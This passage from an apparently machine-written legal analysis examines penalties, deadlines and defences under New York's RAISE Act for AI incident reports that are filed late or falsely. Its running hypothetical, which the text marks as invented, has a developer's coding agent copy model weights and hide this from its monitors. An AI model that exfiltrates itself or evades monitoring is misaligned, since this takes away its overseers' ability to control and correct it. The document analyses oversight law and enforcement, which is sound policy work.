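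The company may try to withhold the meeting notes if a lawyer was present. Attorney-client privilege protects requests for legal advice and the advice itself, but not the underlying facts. Copying a lawyer into the engineer's message wouldn't make that message privileged. Deleting the message would be worse, because a company that reasonably expects an investigation has to preserve relevant documents. Mondaq warned AI companies after the September alert that this duty may arise. If a company destroys evidence it should have kept, a New York court can let the jury assume the evidence would have hurt its case.

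### Three defences

"We hadn't yet determined that the event qualified" is the weakest defence, because the deadline starts once the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that it did. In the invented case, this defence would move the start to 27 May only if the company had lacked those facts until then, but the committee learned nothing new that day.

A developer has a much stronger defence if it argues that the facts were ambiguous. Suppose the monitoring system flags 200 gaps a month and storage faults cause 199 of them. The 10 May alert alone would then indicate a 0.5% chance that an agent deleted something, which is too low for a reasonable belief. The backup copy made the storage explanation untenable, so from 12 May the developer could no longer argue that the evidence of deception was ambiguous, though it might still argue this about the catastrophic risk.

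This defence needs evidence from the time. Messages in which engineers list and test innocent explanations would help the company a great deal. The defence would be much weaker if nobody examined the alert for three weeks, although the Attorney General would then have to show what the company had learned. A large frontier developer that neglected its alerts might instead have broken the incident-response promises in its own framework.

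The third defence, that an outside contractor held the facts, depends on what the developer hired the contractor to do. The rule that a company knows what its employees learn on the job also covers its other agents, meaning outsiders who act on its behalf. The Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reaffirmed the rule in *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010). A contractor hired to watch for tampering and report it to the developer looks like an agent, so the Attorney General could argue that the deadline started on 11 May. A company that only rents out the storage space where the logs are kept does not look like an agent. The developer would reply that the Act refers to the developer "learning" facts, which suggests that someone at the developer must actually receive them. That reply is reasonable for a one-day delay, but it would be much less convincing if the developer had told the contractor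 to hold its findings until the end of the month.

The engineer's knowledge should count as the company's. *Kirschner* allows a narrow exception for an agent who has totally abandoned the company's interests. An engineer who keeps quiet to protect a product launch is still acting partly for the company, but one who sold the weights to a competitor and hid the evidence might qualify.

No court seems to have decided when a developer learns the facts in an alert if another AI system reads it first. A developer might use one model to review the logs of another, and the reviewing model could produce an accurate report that no employee opens for two days. The rule about agents developed for people and companies, so the safer guess is that the developer learns the facts when an employee reads the report. That would give developers a reason to leave such reports unread. DIGIT could address this by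 regulation.

### What a false statement would add

A company that misses the deadline and also lies breaks two rules. Section 1421(4) forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also must not mislead anyone about whether it follows its own framework.

Suppose the Manhattan developer releases a new model on 18 May and states in the transparency report that no agent has ever evaded its monitoring, though the engineer and the managers have known otherwise for days. The Attorney General could bring a claim over that statement as well as over the late report, and the claim over the statement is in some ways easier to prove. The statement has a public date and fixed wording, and the office has to show only that it was materially false, not when the 72 hours started.

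The Act exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The employee who wrote the sentence may have believed it, but if she never asked the safety team, the company would have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable. The company would have a stronger case if she had asked on 9 May, the day before the alert, and nobody had told her that anything had changed.

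Section 1421(4) covers statements, so a company that stays silent doesn't violate it by failing to report. But the statements don't have to be public. A false answer to DIGIT or a misleading document meant for business partners could also violate the section. The false line in Uber's agreement with its hackers shows how such a document might arise, although that agreement concerned a data breach.

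Concealment would also change how a court sees the rest of the evidence. A judge who read the agreement to call the event "a logging anomaly" would be less likely to believe that the company was honestly unsure. Because the penalty depends partly on the severity of the violation, the lie could cost the company more on the first claim as well as the second.

### When the Attorney General runs out of time

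The RAISE Act sets no time limit for suing, so the general rules in New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules (CPLR) apply. The best fit is CPLR 214(2), which allows three years to sue for a penalty "created or imposed by statute". The Court of Appeals applied that rule to the state's securities-fraud law in *People v. Credit Suisse* (2018) because that law imposed liability that hadn't existed before. The duty to report AI incidents is also new. No court has yet ruled on the RAISE Act, so applying the three-year limit to it is an inference.

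The three years would normally run from the violation, not from the day the Attorney General learns of it. A report is overdue once the 72 hours have passed. If the Manhattan developer's report was due on 15 May 2027 and it never filed, the Attorney General would have until 15 May 2030. The office could argue that the company commits a new violation each day it fails to report. But missing a fixed deadline looks more like a single violation, so relying on that argument would be risky.

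Near the end of the limitations period, the two sides might swap arguments. If the Attorney General sued on 20 May 2030, the case would be too late if the reporting deadline had been 15 May 2027, but on time if it had been 23 May 2027. The company would then have an incentive to argue that it had understood the incident earlier than the state claims.

The RAISE Act has no equivalent of section 899-aa's clause on hidden breaches, so the Attorney General would have to use equitable estoppel. This doctrine stops a defendant from relying on a time limit if its own deception caused the plaintiff to sue late. The Court of Appeals applied the doctrine in *Simcuski v. Saeli* (1978) to a surgeon accused of lying to his patient about the cause of her injury. In *Zumpano v. Quinn* (2006), the court held that a wrongdoer doesn't lose the protection of a time limit merely by keeping quiet.

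A developer that never reports and never mentions the incident would therefore probably be safe from suit after three years. Estoppel becomes much more plausible if the Attorney General wrote to the company in June 2027 to ask about incidents and the company falsely said there had been none. The office would still have to show that it relied on the answer and sued promptly once it had reason to doubt it. Sending such letters to every large frontier developer would be an easy precaution.

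The Attorney General could gain time in two other ways. Each false statement is a separate violation, so a lie published in 2029 could support a new claim until 2032, even after the claim over the missing report had expired. The Attorney General also has six years to sue under section 63(12), because the legislature changed the law after *Credit Suisse*. That section requires repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. One missed report might not meet that requirement, but a false safety claim published to thousands of customers fits it better. It is unsettled whether the office could use the longer period to collect the RAISE Act's penalties or only to seek the remedies in section 63(12), such as restitution and an injunction.

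## What would a late AI incident report cost, and would the cost deter delay?

A large frontier developer that reports a critical safety incident late faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Every such developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A fine that small is unlikely to deter a company with a strong reason to wait. Many developers may report on time anyway, because a prompt report is confidential, while a lawsuit over a late one is normally public.

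### Is a late report a failure to report?

The penalties are in section 1427, part of the enacted text that the New York State Senate publishes. A large frontier developer is liable if it does any of these things:

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the Act requires
- makes a false or misleading statement of the kind that section 1421(4) forbids
- "fails to report an incident as required by" section 1422
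- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework

The list of penalized failures doesn't mention lateness. A developer that filed on day ten could argue that it did report, and the drafting gives that argument some support. Section 1428, on registration, penalizes a developer that "fails to timely pay" its share of DIGIT's costs, so the legislature knew how to write a penalty for lateness. The earlier bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), also penalized any violation of the section that contained its 72-hour deadline, whereas the final text lists specific failures.

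The Attorney General would point to the words "as required". Section 1422 requires a report within 72 hours, so a report filed on day ten is not made as required. If filing at any time were enough, those words would add very little, and a developer could miss the deadline without penalty. Section 899-aa has no such words beside "failed notification", so the Attorney General has a stronger argument about late AI reports than about late breach notices, and should win it.

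It is less certain that the penalty applies to the 24-hour warning about immediate danger. Section 1422 tells the developer to "disclose" the incident to an authority, while section 1427 penalizes a failure to "report" one. A company could argue that the penalty covers only the filing with DIGIT. That would be odd, since the 24-hour warning is the more urgent duty. If the Attorney General is right, a developer that neither warns the police nor files with DIGIT has committed two violations.

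### Who pays, and what raises the amount

A smaller frontier developer that earns $450 million a year must meet the 72-hour deadline, but it owes no penalty under section 1427 if it never files. Whether the penalties apply depends on revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer whose revenue grows from $300 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 is not subject to them until January 2028.

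The 2025 bill would have covered such a company if it had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The switch to a revenue threshold exempted developers that had built powerful models but weren't yet earning much from them, as Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*.

Because the Act doesn't require knowing or reckless conduct, a large developer is liable even if two departments each thought the other had filed the report.

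A court sets the penalty by "the severity of the violation", which the Act doesn't explain. The phrase refers to the violation, not the incident. Suppose one developer reports a mass poisoning four hours late because its staff were locked out of the portal, and another spends six months hiding an agent's tampering that hurt nobody. The second developer's violation is more severe, even though its incident did less harm.

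DFS weighs fifteen factors when it penalizes a financial firm, and a court could use some of them, such as how long the violation lasted and whether it was deliberate. A court would find it harder to use the company's wealth, because a violation isn't more severe when a richer company commits it. There is no minimum penalty, so a court could impose a token sum.

### How many violations is one hidden incident?

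With *n* violations, of which only the earliest counts as the first, the highest total is

$1 million + $3 million × (*n* − 1).

Three late reports could therefore cost $7 million, and ten could cost $28 million.

A single incident can also produce more than one violation. The invented Manhattan developer's coding agent copied model weights and hid this from the monitors. The developer reported the incident nearly thirteen days late and meanwhile published a false statement about its monitoring. Suppose its framework also promised to check every gap in an agent's log within 24 hours and to report every incident by the legal deadline, and the developer broke both promises.

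| Conduct | Does it count separately? | Highest running total |
|---|---|---|
| The report to DIGIT is late | Yes | $1 million |
| A transparency report falsely states that no agent has evaded the monitors | Very likely, as a different act on a different day | $4 million |
| Staff take more than 24 hours to check the log gap, against the framework | Probably, since this happened before any report was due | $7 million |
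| Missing the legal deadline also breaks the framework's promise to meet it | Doubtful, since this is the same lateness under another name | $10 million |

The company would argue that the Attorney General is charging one episode several times. That argument is good against the last row but weak against the false statement, which the company could have avoided even after missing the deadline. A realistic ceiling for this case is $7 million.

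Counting framework breaches gives developers' lawyers a reason to take numbers out of the frameworks, even though the Act requires frameworks to describe their procedures "in detail". A promise to check log gaps within 24 hours is riskier for a developer than a promise to check them "promptly".

The legislature set a penalty "for each day" in section 1428 but left those words out of section 1427, which makes it harder to count each day without a report as a new violation under section 1427.

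### When is a violation "subsequent"?

Suppose investigators discover two unreported incidents, from March and June 2027, and the Attorney General sues over both at once. If "subsequent" means later in time, the June violation has a $3 million maximum and the total can reach $4 million. If it means a violation after a court has penalized the company, both are first violations and the maximum total is $2 million. With ten incidents, the maximum is $28 million under the first reading and $10 million under the second.

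The company would argue that the higher tier exists to punish developers that ignore a warning, and that nobody had warned it before June. It could quote the bill sponsor's announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, which says the $3 million is for "repeat violations". But a company can repeat a violation even if nobody caught the first one. The Act also has no words such as "after a judgment", which the legislature could easily have added. The more natural reading is that the higher tier covers any violation that comes later in time than the first, though no court has considered the question and judges are often cautious with penalties.

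The first violation apparently doesn't have to be of the same kind as the second. A developer that pays a small penalty in 2027 over a missing quarterly summary could face a penalty of up to $3 million for a late incident report in 2029. This gives the Attorney General a reason to bring an easy case early. But if the company settles that case without admitting anything, it may later deny that there was a first violation. The office could prevent this by having the company agree in the settlement that the violation counts as its first.

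### The $1,000-a-day penalty

The Act's daily penalty covers disclosure statements, not incident reports. A disclosure statement is the registration that large frontier developers must file with DIGIT, and the penalty applies when a developer operates in New York without a current one or leaves false information in it. DIGIT can impose the penalty after a hearing, without going to court, and can also collect any unpaid share of DIGIT's running costs.

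A developer that registers thirty days late would owe $30,000, and one that never registered would owe $1 million after 1,000 days. This penalty is small, but it grows with each day of delay. By contrast, a developer that files an incident report one day late could already be fined the maximum for that violation, and a longer delay would raise the fine only if the court considered the violation more severe.

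### How the design differs from the breach law

| | Section 899-aa (data breaches) | Section 1427 (AI) |
|---|---|---|
| What the penalty counts | Failed notifications, up to $20 each | Violations, up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one |
| Cap on the total | $250,000 | None |
| Minimum | $5,000 | None |
| State of mind | Knowing or reckless | None needed |
| Damages for people who were harmed | Yes | No |
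| Injunction | Yes | Not mentioned |

Unlike the maximum penalty in the breach law, the maximum under section 1427 does not depend on the number of victims. It is $1 million for a first late report, whether the incident broke one person's arm or killed sixty people.

The lack of damages matters most to people injured because of the delay. Suppose a medication agent injures a patient in Albany, the developer does not report it, and the same fault injures a woman in Buffalo a week later. The penalty goes to the state, and the Act gives her no right to sue over the missed deadline. She could still sue for ordinary negligence, because the Act does not change existing rights. But if she based her claim on the late report, she would have to show that an earlier one would have prevented her injury. That is difficult because DIGIT has no express power to switch a model off.

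### Why there is no equivalent of Uber's $148 million

A developer would need to commit fifty violations, each penalized at the maximum, to owe New York $148 million, the full amount of the Uber settlement. Three such violations would cover New York's own share of that settlement, about $5.1 million.

Uber's total was so large because it had lost the data of people across the country, and fifty-one jurisdictions each had a notice law to enforce. An AI developer, by contrast, owes one report to one office in each state that has a reporting law. Crowell & Moring names only New York, California and Illinois as the states that created the current standard for incident reporting. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) puts California's cap at $1 million per violation, even for a repeat offender. For a first late report, New York and California together could therefore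 collect at most $2 million.

Other states could join through their general consumer protection laws, but those claims would need something like a misleading safety promise, because a state with no reporting deadline can't charge a developer with missing one. According to Legal 500, thirteen new attorneys general take office in January 2027, some of whom campaigned on AI safety and similar issues. A large joint case is therefore possible, though it would be more about deception than lateness.

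### Why the maximum fell from $10 million

The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. In December, Governor Hochul sent back a version that replaced the whole text with language close to SB 53. Her draft had a flat cap of $1 million and a fifteen-day deadline for most incidents, according to Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*. The final agreement restored the 72-hour deadline and added the $3 million tier. The sponsor's announcement calls this an increase, which is true compared with California, but $3 million is a tenth of the maximum the legislature had passed.

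Hochul's stated objection was that the bill's duties were too vague, which doesn't explain a cut in the fines. The simplest explanation is that the lower figure came with the California text. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that AI companies had been urging the state to follow SB 53 more closely. Andrews also links the changes to industry pressure in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

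Critics suspected that campaign money had influenced Hochul. Dayen notes that a venture capitalist who opposed the bill and the industry group Tech:NYC had both recently held fundraisers for her. But Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, had also raised $250,000 for her, and her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have no effect on government decisions. Her motives can't be established from the public record. Two New York lawyers, Berman and Oberfield (2025), describe the resulting stakes as "modest" in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*.

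### Is $1 million enough to deter delay?

A company that thinks only about money will delay when the delay is worth more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the penalty is $1 million and the chance of paying it is one in four, the expected cost is $250,000.

Larger penalties are again under discussion. At the end of October 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as the RAISE Act 2.0. It would set penalties of up to $1 million per day for a first violation and $3 million per day for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. The next table assumes that the court imposes the maximum and that a thirteen-day delay is worth $2 million to the developer because it keeps a product launch on schedule.

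| Version | First report, 13 days late | First report, 90 days late | Chance of a penalty that makes the 13-day delay a bad bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as enacted | $1 million | $1 million | None is high enough |
| 2025 bill | $10 million | $10 million | Above 20% |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | $13 million | $90 million | Above about 15% |

Under the enacted version, the developer gains more from delay than it loses, even if it is certain to pay the penalty. The 2025 bill would have changed that, but it also capped the penalty at a flat amount. Only the daily penalty adds as much for the ninetieth day of delay as for the first.

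The $2 million estimate is the least reliable figure here, and it is probably too high for many incidents, because a breach letter tells thousands of customers that they may have a claim, while a report to DIGIT is confidential and wouldn't by itself stop a launch. A developer that gains only $50,000 by waiting would be deterred by the $1 million maximum fine if the chance of paying it were above 5%. The gain is larger when the report could reach the Attorney General and help start a wider investigation, so the fine deters delay least in those cases.

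Once the deadline has passed, the penalty for reporting late can also discourage a developer from reporting at all. Suppose a developer realises on day ten that it should have reported, and its lawyers expect a $300,000 penalty if it comes forward. If it stays silent and lies to cover the gap, it risks $4 million for the missing report and the false statement. Silence has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of discovery is below 7.5%. If the Attorney General sought only $50,000 from companies that came forward, that threshold would fall to 1.25%. Lower penalties for voluntary late reports would therefore probably bring in more of them, and the severity test allows for such reductions. The discount would have to be small enough that developers still had reason to meet the deadline.

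New York's record is a poor guide to how well fines deter late reporting. Uber's first penalty was too small to be a fair test. Delta Dental reported its 2023 breach late even though DFS had already penalized Residential and Carnival, but those penalties may have persuaded many other firms to report on time, and those firms don't appear in settlements.

New York's thirty-day limit for breach letters offers a fairer test of deadlines. A researcher could compare the time between discovery and notice before and after the limit took effect in December 2024, using states that didn't change their laws as a control. Even a clear result would be about ordinary companies, most of which have far less money than an AI developer.

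### Orders, outside examiners and publicity

People who find the fines too small often say that fines were never the main threat. If a developer earns $10 billion a year and 6% of that comes from New York, a court order keeping its models out of the state would cost it about $1.6 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine for a first late report.

The 2025 bill allowed injunctions for violations, but section 1427, as enacted, provides only for monetary penalties. The Attorney General could still seek an order under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, though one late report may not be enough for that. A settlement is easier, because a company can agree to terms that a court couldn't impose under section 1427. Uber, for example, accepted ten years of outside security assessments in a settlement. The RAISE Act 2.0 would let the Attorney General ask a court to halt dangerous activities,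 including by restricting a model's deployment in New York, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

Outside monitoring would raise the chance that a delay is discovered, instead of raising the fine. The new bill would require state-licensed independent examiners to evaluate developers' safety practices. Ben Snyder, director of state policy at Encode, told StateScoop that regulators now learn about AI risks mostly from what companies volunteer and from employees who speak up, sometimes sacrificing their careers. He added that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had limited access and only a few days.

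Snyder is promoting a bill, but the arithmetic supports him. Raising the chance of discovery from 5% to 50% increases the expected penalty tenfold, as does raising the maximum from $1 million to $10 million. PYMNTS describes the audits as annual, so an examiner might find a hidden incident up to a year late. That is too slow to protect anyone from the original fault, but a developer deciding whether to hide an incident would know to expect an audit.

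The bill would also require a senior officer to certify the company's filings. An executive who would not be deterred by a $1 million fine on her employer may be more reluctant to sign a false statement herself, particularly after Joseph Sullivan's conviction.

Under current law, concern for reputation may deter delay more than the fine does. If a developer reports on time, the public may see the incident only as part of an anonymous figure in DIGIT's annual summary. If it reports late and the Attorney General sues, customers and investors learn about both the incident and the delay. A careful company therefore has good reason to prefer the confidential report, but neither publicity nor the fine is likely to deter a company that expects never to be caught.
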